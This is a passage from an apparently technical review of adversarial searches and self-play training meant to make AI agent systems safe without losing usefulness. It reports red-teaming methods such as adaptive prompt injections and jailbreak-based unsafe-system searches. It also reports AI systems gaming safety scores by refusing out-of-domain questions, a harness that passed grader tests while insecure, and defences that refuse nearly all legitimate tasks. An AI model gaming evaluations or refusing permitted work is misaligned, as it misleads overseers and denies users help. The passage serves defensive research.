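Against B, the fully opposed adversary prefers disruption only if p is above one half. At p = 0.1 it uses harm against all four teams, as a safety-only adversary would, and the designer picks B. If the designer also weighted safety by p, the adversary would minimise q + s again, however rare the attacks were. So for systems that attackers rarely reach, whether the adversary's payoff matters can depend on how the designer weights rare harms.

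### Which adversary measures worst-case safety

A safety-only adversary with perfect search finds the worst-case safety of every design. An adversary with a different payoff may choose another attack, which leaves safety the same or higher. The fully opposed adversary disrupts B and leaves its safety at 4.5, although B's worst-case safety is 3.5. An estimate of B's worst-case safety based on that attack would therefore be one point too high.

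There is a limit to this error. Let a* be the attack that the fully opposed adversary chooses and h the most harmful attack. The adversary chose a* because it leaves a sum at least as low:

q(d, a*) + η · s(d, a*) ≤ q(d, h) + η · s(d, h)

Rearranging gives

s(d, a*) − s(d, h) ≤ [ q(d, h) − q(d, a*) ] / η

The overestimate of safety is therefore at most the extra quality that the chosen attack destroys, divided by the weight on safety. For B with η = 1, this bound is (3.0 − 1.0) / 1 = 2 points, and the actual error is 1 point. If η were above 2, the adversary would switch to harm and the error would disappear. A heavy weight on safety makes a fully opposed adversary behave more like a safety-only one.

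The quality-preserving adversary also overrates safety in the example, though by less. Using it gives 3.7 for B and 2.6 for D, while the true worst cases are 3.5 and 2.4. It works poorly for fragile designs. If every attack on a team also ruined the trip, no attack would count as a success, and the team would look perfectly safe even if the attacker could empty the traveller's bank account. A search with this adversary therefore needs a separate test of what happens when the task fails.

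In practice no search is perfect, and a weak attacker can cause larger errors than a different payoff. Nöther and colleagues tried six models as the adversary in the travel environment and averaged the safety scores for the five strongest attacks each found. The average was 2.2 with Gemma3 and 4.84 with a small Mistral model. A designer who used the small Mistral model would have concluded that the team had almost no safety problem. Comparing two payoffs is therefore fair only if both adversaries are about equally good at finding the attacks they look for.

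A partial remedy that takes little extra work is to record safety for every attack the program tries, whatever payoff guides the search, and to report the lowest value. But an adversary that gets its highest payoff from disruption will spend most of its attempts on disruption, so the record will probably contain few harmful attacks.

A more expensive remedy uses two adversaries, one that minimises safety and one that minimises attacked quality, in separate runs. Adding their results gives a more pessimistic total than one adversary that minimises the sum:

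min s(d, a) + min q(d, a) ≤ min [ s(d, a) + q(d, a) ]

For B, the separate adversaries find a safety of 3.5 and a quality of 1.0, a total of 4.5, while the joint adversary can only lower the total to 5.5 because no single attack in the table achieves both of B's worst values. The total of 4.5 is too pessimistic as a forecast of any one run, but it suits a company that expects some attackers to want money and others to want the service to stop. Using separate adversaries also gives separate safety and quality results, which matters if the designer doesn't want to add them up.

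### Sums and safety floors

In a summed score, enough quality can make up for any lack of safety. D beats B in the fully opposed game because it keeps working during attacks. D's total is 4.2 + 3.6 + 2.4 = 10.2, and B's is 4.0 + 1.0 + 4.5 = 9.5. D scores 2.8 points higher than B across the two quality scores, which outweighs scoring 2.1 points lower on safety.

One response is to raise the weight on safety to η = 1.5. B then wins with 11.75 points, ahead of C with 11.7 and D with 11.4. But B's total still includes a safety score of 4.5, which it gets only because the adversary is occupied with disrupting it. The designer therefore ends up with a safer team partly because of a measurement error.

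A floor on worst-case safety deals with the problem directly:

maximise quality, subject to: minimum over a of s(d, a) ≥ F

A floor of F = 3 excludes A and D, and B beats C on clean quality (4.0 against 2.5). B also beats C on the sum from the fully opposed game, 9.5 to 9.3. D stays excluded however high its quality. The result still depends heavily on the floor, since clean quality would favour D with F = 2 and C with F = 4. But it is easier to argue about whether spam is acceptable in the worst case than about how many points of trip quality would offset it.

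The safety score checked against the floor has to come from a safety-only search. If the designer used the score from the fully opposed adversary, B would pass a floor of 4 with its apparent score of 4.5. The floor also needs a margin for noise. The safety score of MaMa's newspaper team averaged 4.26 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so a team that clears a floor by a tenth of a point in one evaluation could easily fall below it in the next.

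Floors can also select designs that weighted sums never reach. Nöther and colleagues reweight their finished archive with the rule μ · quality + (1 − μ) · safety, where μ is between 0 and 1. Applied to clean quality and worst-case safety in the invented example, this rule never selects D, because D beats A only if μ is below 0.75 and beats B only if μ is above about 0.85. D is on the Pareto frontier, but it lies below the straight line between A and B, and no choice of weight selects such a point.

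The same substitution can also reduce usefulness, as it apparently did for the barely useful personal assistant that MaMa designed against three compromised agents. A minimum requirement for clean quality would have ruled that assistant out. If no design had met the requirement, the search would at least have made the conflict obvious.

### Committing to a design that attackers can study

So far the designer has moved first and the adversary has responded. Two other standard ways to solve a game are max–min, where a player picks the option with the best worst case whatever the opponent wants, and Nash equilibrium, which suits players who choose at the same time. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the answers differ. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

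| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a gives the leader a higher payoff than row b in both columns, so if the players move together, she plays a, the follower plays c, and she gets 1. Her max-min value is also 1. If she can commit first, she does better with b, because the follower then plays d and she gets 2. She can do even better by committing to choose between a and b with a fair coin toss. The follower then expects 0.5 from either column, and if he chooses d, the leader gets 2.5 on average.

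Commitment helps here because the leader can steer the follower towards an outcome they both like, whereas a zero-sum game has no such outcome. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the Nash, max–min and Stackelberg solutions all give the same answer. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) likewise states that committing to the best randomised strategy in a zero-sum game neither hurts nor helps.

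The agreement is guaranteed only for randomised strategies. A designer who releases one fixed team has committed to a pure strategy, and can do worse by moving first. In MaMa's version of the invented game, the designer gets 7.5 whoever moves first, because harm is the adversary's best attack on every team and B is the best team against harm.

In the fully opposed game on attacked quality plus safety, by contrast, C guarantees the designer 6.8. If the adversary had to choose first, it could do no better than harm, and the designer would get 7.0. If the designer can randomise, her best plan is to use C about 88% of the time and D about 12%. Harm and disruption then both leave her with 6.88 on average, and covert harm leaves her with more.

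That small gain exists only if the attacker knows the probabilities but not which team he is facing. If he can use a few test requests to tell C from D, he will disrupt C and harm D, and the average falls to 6.71, which is worse than always using C. Randomising works for airport police because an attacker may watch their patrols for weeks and still not know where they will be tomorrow. An agent team that runs the same code all year lacks this unpredictability. The designer could add it by drawing the approving agent at random in every run, after the adversary has chosen which agent to corrupt. The search can treat such a team as one design, so the designer gets the benefit of randomising without maintaining several products.

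Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, for two-player games in general, a leader who can randomise does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so they don't automatically extend to a designer who faces two independent attackers in the same run.

In general-sum games, committing first can benefit the leader greatly, but the benefit depends on knowing what the follower wants. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' security games, the defender much prefers an attack on one target to an attack on another, and her patrols have to cover both targets together. If she commits first, she patrols only half the time, which leaves the preferred target just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and her payoff is 9.5. If both move at once, she patrols all the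 time, the attacker chooses the other target, and her payoff is −2. The designer of an agent team could similarly leave a mild attack open to draw adversaries away from a worse one, but if she has misjudged their payoff, she has weakened her defences for nothing. A fully opposed adversary is never drawn away from the worse attack, so a search that uses one won't reward this kind of design.

### Ties, near-ties and uncertain motives

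In the coin-toss example, the leader got 2.5 because the follower, who was indifferent, chose the column she preferred. If he had chosen the other one, she would have got 0.5. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Korzhyk and colleagues defend this as a technical convenience, since the leader can generally make the follower strictly prefer the column she wants by shifting her probabilities slightly. In their small game, she can do this by playing b 51% of the time, which lowers her payoff by only 0.01.

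This defence requires the leader to randomise with accurate probabilities and to know the follower's payoffs almost exactly. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is typical. For almost all payoffs, the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy whose value to her doesn't depend on how the follower breaks ties, or a randomised strategy to which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. So when a designer's best commitment is one fixed team, the payoff from it usually doesn't depend on how the adversary breaks ties.

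"Almost all payoffs" excludes exact ties, but these should be common in automated design. MaMa's safety judge rates each run on a five-point scale, and the program runs each attack only once during the search, so many attacks on a design will get the same score. Ties don't matter under MaMa's own formula, because attacks with equal safety give the designer equal totals. They do matter if she also scores quality under attack while the adversary ignores it. For example, two attacks might both leave safety at 3, but one leaves the trip intact and the other ruins it. A cautious designer would count the ruined trip, because she can't rely on the adversary to choose the milder attack.

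Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend this caution to near-ties. Their leader considers a whole set of plausible responses and maximises her payoff under the worst of them:

maximise over x: [ minimum over y in the plausible set Y(x) of the leader's payoff from (x, y) ]

The set includes followers whose payoffs differ a little from the leader's estimate and followers who don't optimise perfectly. Zhao and colleagues prove that a set of approximate equilibria covers both cases. With a single follower, this set contains every response whose payoff is within a tolerance ε of the best one. They tested this on a simulated economy in which the leader sets taxes, and the resulting policies raised welfare by up to 15%, even with taxpayers whose behaviour the leader had not encountered in training.

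In agent design, the tolerance ε is the number of safety points that an adversary seeking harm might give up, by mistake or in pursuit of another aim. At ε = 0, the adversary is safety-only and breaks ties against the designer. When ε is so large that every attack is plausible, the designer is solving the fully opposed game. In the invented example, when the designer's score includes clean quality, attacked quality and safety, B is the best choice while ε is below 1. At ε = 1, disruption becomes a plausible attack on B, which lowers B's total from 10.5 to 9.5, and the designer should switch to D. The choice between B and D therefore depends on whether real attackers would give up a full point of harm to stop the work.

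## Design searches that protect task quality

MaMa rewarded its designer for clean quality but left quality out of its adversary's objective. Evolution Under Fire (Wang and colleagues) includes quality for both, since the designer can build only on harnesses that remain useful and the adversary gets credit only for attacks that leave the user's task completed. AgentBreeder (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) and Harmony Harness (Yu and colleagues) reward the designer for quality, but they test safety with fixed attacks and so have no adversary whose objective could include it.

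| Search | Quality in the designer's goal | Quality in the adversary's goal |
|---|---|---|
| MaMa | Clean quality, added to safety | None |
| Evolution Under Fire | Minimum levels and separate objectives for clean and attacked quality | An attack counts only if the user's task succeeds |
| AgentBreeder | A separate objective, measured on exam questions | No adaptive adversary |
| Harmony Harness | A separate objective, measured by functional tests | No adaptive adversary |

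Work of this kind commonly requires the designer to protect task quality. *HASTE* (2026), which adapts a harness to a new threat from as little as one attack report, aims to improve safety while preserving task completion. *SHE* (2026) keeps changes to a safety harness only after validity checks and a comparison with the best harness so far.

### A minimum level of usefulness

Evolution Under Fire keeps the model, tools and tests fixed and rewrites only the harness. One GPT-5 agent reads a harness's code and run records to diagnose what went wrong, and a second writes the changes. A harness can make at most 16 model calls per task, so the designer can't make it safer by adding unlimited checks.

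The search develops a new harness further only if it keeps at least 80% of the starting harness's successes on each of three measures, which are clean quality, attacked quality and validator utility. Validator utility is the share of the attacker's goals that the harness can still carry out when the user legitimately asks for them. A travel team that can't send mail would resist every phishing attack but score badly on validator utility.

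Wang and colleagues ran the search on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the starting harness completed 27 of 60 tasks without an attack, 202 of 560 under attack, and all 28 of the attacker's goals when asked to do so directly. A new harness therefore needs at least 22, 162 and 23 successes, respectively, before later harnesses can build on its code. If it falls short, the designer can still learn from its records.

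This rule only prevents a collapse in quality, since a harness can lose almost a fifth of its usefulness and still pass. Pareto selection has to reward quality above that minimum. It compares safety and quality separately, so nobody has to decide how many completed tasks would offset one successful attack.

The scores are also estimates from a limited number of tests, and the program allows for this when it picks the next harness to change. If a harness succeeded in s of n cases, the program draws a plausible success rate from the distribution

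Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

which describes how likely each possible rate is after those results, if all rates were equally likely beforehand. It makes one draw for every harness on every measure, drops each harness that another one beats on the drawn rates, and picks at random from the rest. For 27 successes in 60 tasks, most draws fall between about 33% and 57%. For 282 successful attacks in 560 attempts, most fall between 46% and 54%. A harness that did slightly worse on the 60 clean tasks therefore still has a reasonable chance of being on the frontier in some draws.

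Wang and colleagues compared Pareto selection with two simpler rules, giving each search 128 attempts. Pareto selection lowered attack success to 9.3%, compared with 19.1% for choosing at random among all sufficiently useful harnesses and 28.0% for always changing the most recent one. Under that last rule, attack success had risen again to 44.1% by the final harness. Yet Pareto selection produced the fewest harnesses that met the usefulness requirement (33, against 45 and 63), so meeting the requirement evidently does little by itself to make a harness safe.

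### Attacks that leave the task intact

After the first round of harness design, the program searches for new attacks. It starts from cases where a useful harness completed the user's task and resisted the benchmark's attack. An attacker model then rewrites only the malicious text in the outside content the agent reads.

The search found 101 distinct attacks that achieved the harmful goal and kept the 82 that left the task completed. A safety-only adversary would also have kept the other 19. The difference is fairly small, but the attacker model had explicit notes on how to preserve the task, and without them it might have found many more attacks that broke it. The 101 also exclude attacks that ruined the task without achieving the harmful goal, which a fully opposed adversary could have valued.

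The harness search then resumes with the 82 attacks. Resisting them becomes another objective, and completing the user's tasks during them becomes another minimum requirement. This protects task quality under attack, but mostly against attackers who aren't trying to reduce it. A harness that fails to complete the user's tasks when an attacker floods it with pointless work could still pass.

The attacks often worked on harnesses other than the one they had defeated. Wang and colleagues replayed all 82 attacks against four other harnesses, and 43 achieved the harmful goal on every one. In 36 cases the user's task also succeeded on all four. The attacks therefore exposed some shared weaknesses, which makes them more useful to a designer than attacks that defeat a single harness.

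### Safety and usefulness on AgentDyn

The selected harness reduced attack success from 50.4% to 3.0%. Task quality rose from 45.0% to 46.7% without attacks, which is one extra task out of 60, and from 36.1% to 39.1% under attack. However, when a user legitimately requested the 28 attacker goals, the harness could carry out only 25 of them, down from all 28.

Several published defences blocked at least as many attacks, but at a much higher cost. The table gives some of Wang and colleagues' results from running these defences with GPT-4o-mini.

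| Harness or defence | Clean tasks completed (of 60) | Attacked tasks completed (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| Evolved harness | 28 | 219 | 17 |
| ActGuard | 24 | 138 | 10 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| DRIFT | 9 | 89 | 11 |
| MELON | 3 | 10 | 0 |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and treats an action as suspicious if it appears in both runs. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 3 of the 60 ordinary tasks. Many of these tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in outside content, so a defence that treats all such instructions as suspicious also blocks legitimate work.

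AgentWatcher is more relevant to the choice of adversary because most of its loss in task quality occurs under attack. It traces each proposed action to the text that influenced it and has a monitor check that text against rules. Without attacks, the agent completed nearly as many tasks with AgentWatcher as with the starting harness, but under attack it completed only 53 of 560. A search that scored task quality without attacks, plus safety, as MaMa does, would rate AgentWatcher about as highly as ActGuard, even though the agent completed more than twice as many tasks under attack with ActGuard.

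The comparison favours the evolved harness in some ways. The search selected it using the same 648 test cases that produced its final scores, while the other defences were fixed designs. Some of the reproductions also differ from the originals, and results can change a lot between benchmarks. CaMeL completed no ordinary tasks here, but its implied completion rate on AgentDojo is about 41%. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports 82.8% task completion on that benchmark with no successful attacks, and describes this as twice CaMeL's figure.

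*AgentDyn* (2026) itself describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest frontier models, because research on attacks lags well behind the development of defences. This weakness was visible when Wang and colleagues moved the evolved harness to a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further search. Only 5 of the 560 benchmark attacks succeeded, down from 180 with the starting harness, and quality under attack rose from 60.9% to 63.4%. But 15 of the 82 adaptive attacks (18%) still worked, even though the search had used those attacks to improve the harness. ROPE, a defence that checks where sensitive values came from, stopped all but 3 of the adaptive attacks, but it completed only 62 of the 82 user tasks, compared with 80 for the evolved harness.

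### What the adaptive attacks added

To test whether the new adaptive attacks helped, Wang and colleagues continued the harness search twice from the same saved state, once with the attacks and once without. Each search made 128 further attempts. The two searches produced almost the same number of sufficiently useful harnesses (37 and 38), with similar median quality. The search with adaptive attacks found four useful harnesses that let through at most 32 of the 560 benchmark attacks, while the other search found one.

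The four-against-one result comes from one search of each kind. It is still fairer than a more dramatic comparison, which considers only harnesses that match or exceed the selected harness on all three usefulness measures. The selected harness automatically meets that standard because its own scores set it. It was also the best such harness in the search with adaptive attacks, letting through 17 attacks, while the best in the control let through 146.

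Another control replaced the adaptive attacks with an equal number written by fixed rules. Both searches reached 3.0% attack success on the benchmark, but the search with adaptive attacks kept higher quality on all three measures. So the main benefit of adaptive attacks over rule-based ones seems to have been usefulness rather than safety, at least against the benchmark's own attacks.

The experiment changed both how the attacks were made and what they were meant to achieve, so the quality-preserving payoff could have contributed nothing to the gain. None of the ablations trained a harness against adaptive attacks that damage the task, and a safety-only adversary with the same budget might have done just as well.

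The program is well suited to testing the effect of the adversary's payoff directly. Dropping task completion from its rule for keeping attacks would make the adversary safety-only. The attacker model's instructions would also have to change, because they currently require it to preserve the task. Running both versions from the same saved state would isolate the payoff's effect much better than comparing Evolution Under Fire with MaMa, which also differ in almost every other way.

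### When refusal looks like safety

Wang and colleagues also tried Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 cases covering a wider range of unsafe behaviour. Its released labels mark 1,265 of the requests as ones an agent should not carry out as written. The benchmark does not measure task completion, so they added a language model to judge helpfulness on the other 735.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3% as attack success fell from 82.6% to 62.0%. The 80% rule allowed this drop because it would have accepted helpfulness as low as about 44%. Progent, a defence that limits which tools an agent can use, kept helpfulness at 54.3% but only reduced attack success to 74.6%. Neither option is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how much helpfulness a company would give up.

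Excessive caution is a recurring risk in design searches. *MOAE* (2026), another search with several objectives, warns that its safest candidates can become too conservative and lose task quality, and AgentBreeder produced an extreme case of this.

AgentBreeder starts with seven hand-designed systems, including one in which agents debate and one in which an agent refines its own answers. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new systems by changing an existing one or combining two. The program groups systems with similar names and code and finds the Pareto frontier within each group, so an unusual design can survive even if a different kind of system scores better.

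In blue mode, the search rewards capability and safety. It measures capability with DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge), or GPQA (graduate-level science). It measures safety with SaladData, a collection of harmful questions to which people or programs have added jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). A language model judges the answers using yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

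The capability and safety scores come from different questions, and Rosser and Foerster found that systems could game the safety score by refusing any question outside their domain. Refusing a jailbreak counts as safe, and these refusals don't lower the score on a multiple-choice science test if the system still answers science questions. One system from the GPQA run scored 95.2 out of 100 for safety and 31.2 for capability, about as capable as the starting systems. But its helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, was only 49.6, while the starting systems scored between 85 and 87. Rosser and Foerster excluded systems that gamed the safety score when they chose the best design.

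### How to read the 79.4% improvement

The published abstract reports an average safety uplift of 79.4%, which is a relative improvement in the SaladData score, not the share of attacks blocked. The safest starting system scored 40.8, and the systems selected from the DROP, MMLU and GPQA runs scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2. Those are improvements of about 111%, 107% and 21%, which average 79.4%. The selected systems had an average score of 73.2, a gain of 32.4 points.

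The abstract adds that the search achieved this "while maintaining or improving capability scores", but the individual runs look more like a trade-off.

| Run | Capability of starting systems | Capability of selected system | Safety of selected system | Helpfulness of selected system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 61.4 to 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 77.6 to 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 28.4 to 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

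The system selected in the DROP run was much safer, but less capable than all but one of the starting systems. In the MMLU run, helpfulness fell by around ten points. Only the GPQA run kept both capability and helpfulness, and its safety gain was so small that the confidence intervals overlap.

The safety scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the safety objective. In a separate evaluation, a system that Hu and colleagues' search had designed for MMLU, with no safety goal, scored 76.4 on SaladData. One of the starting systems, which assigns different roles to its agents, scored 18.0 in the blue-mode tests but the equivalent of 53.6 in the red-mode tests, which reverse the scoring. Because the scores vary this much, the 79.4% figure is weak evidence about how much safety the search added.

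### A search for unsafe systems

AgentBreeder's red mode searches for new systems rather than attacking a fixed one. It keeps the same kind of jailbreak prompts but changes the designer's goal, rewarding systems that both do well on DROP and give unsafe answers. Rosser and Foerster use it to model a company whose evaluation accidentally favours unsafe behaviour. The model that writes the designs isn't told to make them unsafe, so any unsafe design has to emerge through selection.

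The most unsafe system gave harmful answers to 81.6% of the prompts and scored 67.7 on DROP, which is within the range of the starting systems. A system can therefore get a normal score on a capability test while being very easy to jailbreak. However, the starting systems were already unsafe. The worst of them gave harmful answers to 76.8% of the prompts, and the 4.8-point difference is within the margin of error.

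The results don't give much support to Rosser and Foerster's conclusion that unsafe systems are easier to find than safe ones. They base this conclusion partly on red mode needing ten generations instead of twenty. But blue mode moved two of its three selected systems by more than 40 points, and the most capable system in the red run gave harmful answers to only 26.0% of the prompts, fewer than any starting system.

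Red mode offers little help in choosing between a safety-only and a quality-aware adversary, because an adversary in the design loop puts pressure on a designer who wants a safe system, and red mode removes that designer. Red mode combines high capability with low safety, much as a quality-preserving attacker wants to do in a single run, but it does so across the system's whole design.

### Solving a task and staying secure

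Yu and colleagues work on agents that write code, where tests can check both the function and the security of the same code. In SecRepoBench, an agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a hidden exploit checks whether it is vulnerable. BaxBench applies both kinds of test to complete web-application backends.

Harmony Harness keeps several harnesses at once, each the best found so far for a different weighting of functionality and security. It compares them with the weighted Tchebycheff rule, which looks at how far a harness falls short of the best value that any harness has reached on each objective:

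g(H) = max[ λ_f · (z_f − f(H)), λ_s · (z_s − s(H)) ]

Here f(H) and s(H) are the functionality and security of harness H, z_f and z_s are the best values so far, and λ_f and λ_s are the weights. A lower g is better. Only the larger weighted shortfall counts, so a harness can't make up for a serious weakness in one measure with a higher score on the other.

Suppose the best functionality so far is 80%, the best security is 90%, and both weights are one half. The first of two hypothetical designs has 80% functionality and 50% security. Its shortfalls are 0 and 40 points, so g = 20. The second has 64% on both. Its shortfalls are 16 and 26 points, so g = 13. The rule selects the second design because its g is lower. Adding the two scores would rank the first design higher, 130 to 128.

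The rule can also select Pareto designs that no weighted sum would select, such as the redundant travel team D from the previous section. With a weight of 0.9 on quality and 0.1 on safety, D's g is 0.27, lower than the open team's 0.30 and the 0.45 of the team with an approval chain.

Separate scores for functionality and security still don't reveal whether an agent achieves both on the same task. An agent that writes working code for half the tasks and secure code for the other half scores 50% on each, but none of its solutions is usable. Yu and colleagues therefore report the share of tasks that are both solved and secure. If F and S are the two separate rates, the joint rate J must satisfy

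max(0, F + S − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(F, S)

The search that optimised security alone scored 70.0% on functionality and 66.7% on security. Those two scores would allow a joint rate anywhere from 36.7% to 66.7%, and the actual rate was 46.7%. The following table gives percentages for this search and for other ways of accepting new designs, on the 30 SecRepoBench tasks used in the search.

| Search goal | Functional | Secure | Both |
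|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Optimising security alone raised the security rate by 10 points but did not increase the number of tasks that were both solved and secure. Across the 30 tasks, about 20 solutions were secure, but only 14 of those worked. The resulting gap of 20.0 points between the joint rate and the lower of the separate solve and security rates was the widest of any method tested. The extra secure solutions were for tasks that the agent failed, so an average safety score would improve without any benefit to users.

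This is the clearest evidence in the three searches that the designer needs a quality objective. Adding one afterwards may not work. When Yu and colleagues designed one harness for functionality and another for security and then combined them, the joint rate was 53.3%, lower than when they designed for functionality alone.

The hard constraint did poorly for a different reason. Yu and colleagues explain that such a rule rejects designs below a security threshold but doesn't distinguish between those above it, so security stops improving once it is acceptable. Evolution Under Fire avoids this problem with safety floors by applying the minimum to usefulness and continuing to reduce attack success.

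The Tchebycheff rule accounts for only part of Harmony Harness's results. The full system also separates general changes from benchmark-specific ones and plans a new workflow for each task. The rule reached a joint rate of 63.3% without those features and 76.7% with them. The weighted sum with the same features reached 70.0%, or two tasks fewer out of 30.

The gains carried over to tasks outside the search. The joint rate rose from 50.0% to 86.7% on new tasks with familiar kinds of crashes, and from 36.7% to 66.7% on unfamiliar ones. These results matter more than the scores on the search tasks, because a search can produce designs that game even tests that run real code. In one variant, the designer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the program accepted any new harness that didn't lower functionality. The final harness scored 100% on everything, but Yu and colleagues inspected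 its code and found that it wasn't secure.

Harmony Harness can't show how an adversary's payoff affects a design, because its exploits never adapt. They also test the code after the agent has finished, so they can't disrupt the agent's work, and there is no task quality under attack to measure. The two objectives, functionality and security, also didn't conflict much. In an experiment with the Tchebycheff rule alone, one harness eventually had the best scores for both on the search tasks. Yu and colleagues think the most important next step is to find settings where the two conflict, and they suggest adversarial and prompt-injection tasks as candidates.

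## Attacker–defender training of language models

MaMa and the design searches that followed it keep the language model fixed and change the system around it. Another line of work uses reinforcement learning to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In this training, an attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model misbehave, and usually both keep learning.

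In this training, the defender model takes the place of the agent team. Most of this work uses a single prompt and a single reply, so clean quality is how well the model answers ordinary questions. Attacked quality is how well it answers harmless questions that the attacker has reworded to look dangerous. The payoffs work the same way for agent teams, and either player can win by the same shortcuts. The size of the effects probably differs, because a harness can block every email that lacks approval, while training can only make a model less likely to write a bad one.

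### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, presented, trains one model to play both sides. A round works as follows:

1. The program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Half of the seeds are harmless.
2. The model, instructed as the attacker, rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look dangerous without changing what it asks for. (Half of the seeds skip this step and go straight to the defender.)
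3. The same model, now instructed as the defender, replies. In each role it can reason privately before it writes.
4. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The program turns the labels into rewards and updates the model.

The defender gains a fixed reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of each. It is therefore rewarded for needless refusals as well as for harm, so it is a fully opposed adversary rather than a safety-only one. Two smaller rewards, for following the output format and for keeping the seed's original intent, are not zero-sum.

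Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt at any Nash equilibrium. In this version, an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and no safe reply scores below 0.

To prove this, suppose that at equilibrium the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the worst possible score. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the defender's score is −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

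Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. It also does not guarantee that the model will be useful, since a model that refuses every prompt satisfies the theorem.

### A defender that refuses everything

Two prompts illustrate the problem. One asks for help with a burglary, and the other asks how to kill a Linux process, which sounds violent but is a routine computing question. The table shows the defender's score under the theorem's payoffs, with a helpful answer worth 1, and under Self-RedTeam's main training rewards, with both amounts set to 1.

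| Defender's policy | Theorem: burglary | Theorem: Linux | Training: burglary | Training: Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse only the burglary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer both | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Under the theorem's payoffs, the game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and in both the attacker sends only the burglary prompt. The defender refuses that prompt in both, but it would answer the Linux question in the good equilibrium and refuse it in the bad one. In the bad equilibrium, the attacker can't do better by switching prompts, because every prompt leaves the score at 0. The defender can't do better either, because it never receives the Linux question and so loses nothing by refusing it.

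The bad equilibrium disappears if even a small share of the prompts must be harmless. If that share is p, a defender that refuses only the burglary request scores p on average, while one that refuses everything scores 0.

The training rewards also remove the bad equilibrium without a quota. If the defender refuses both prompts, the attacker now does better by choosing the Linux question, which gives the defender a reward of 0 instead of 2. The defender can then increase its reward by answering the question.

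A safety-only attacker, rewarded only for harmful replies, would bring back the bad equilibrium, in which a useless defender is stable, even if the defender's training rewards stayed the same. Refusals are never harmful, so this attacker would have no reason to send the Linux question, and the defender would never learn that refusing it lowers its reward.

In MaMa, the clean-quality term prevents this because it covers ordinary tasks that no attacker chooses. The danger is greater when a search scores designs only during attacks, which let the locked-down team win in the invented travel example. Self-RedTeam uses both protections, since half of its seeds are harmless and it rewards the attacker for needless refusals. Liu and colleagues' ablations all keep the harmless prompts, so they don't show how much each protection contributes.

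Liu and colleagues reconcile their theorem with the training rewards by adding constraints. A valid attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and a valid defender must not refuse them. They conclude that the theorem then applies "verbatim". That may well be right, but the printed proof no longer establishes it, because the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. A repaired proof could have the defender refuse only the prompts it had been answering unsafely. In practice, the model would then need the skill that the training is supposed to teach, which is telling a disguised request for help with a burglary from a harmless Linux question that sounds alarming.

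Some defences come close to refusing everything. LLM-LAT is a form of adversarial training that works on a model's internal activity. When Liu and colleagues tested it on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Another group measured 62.0% for a released LLM-LAT model based on a slightly older Llama, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the version.

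### Safety and usefulness after self-play

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a Llama model with its safety training already removed. The first two measures in the table are the percentages of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with ready-made jailbreaks. The third is the percentage of alarming but harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered. AlpacaEval is the model's win rate against a reference model, as judged by a language model. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

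| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
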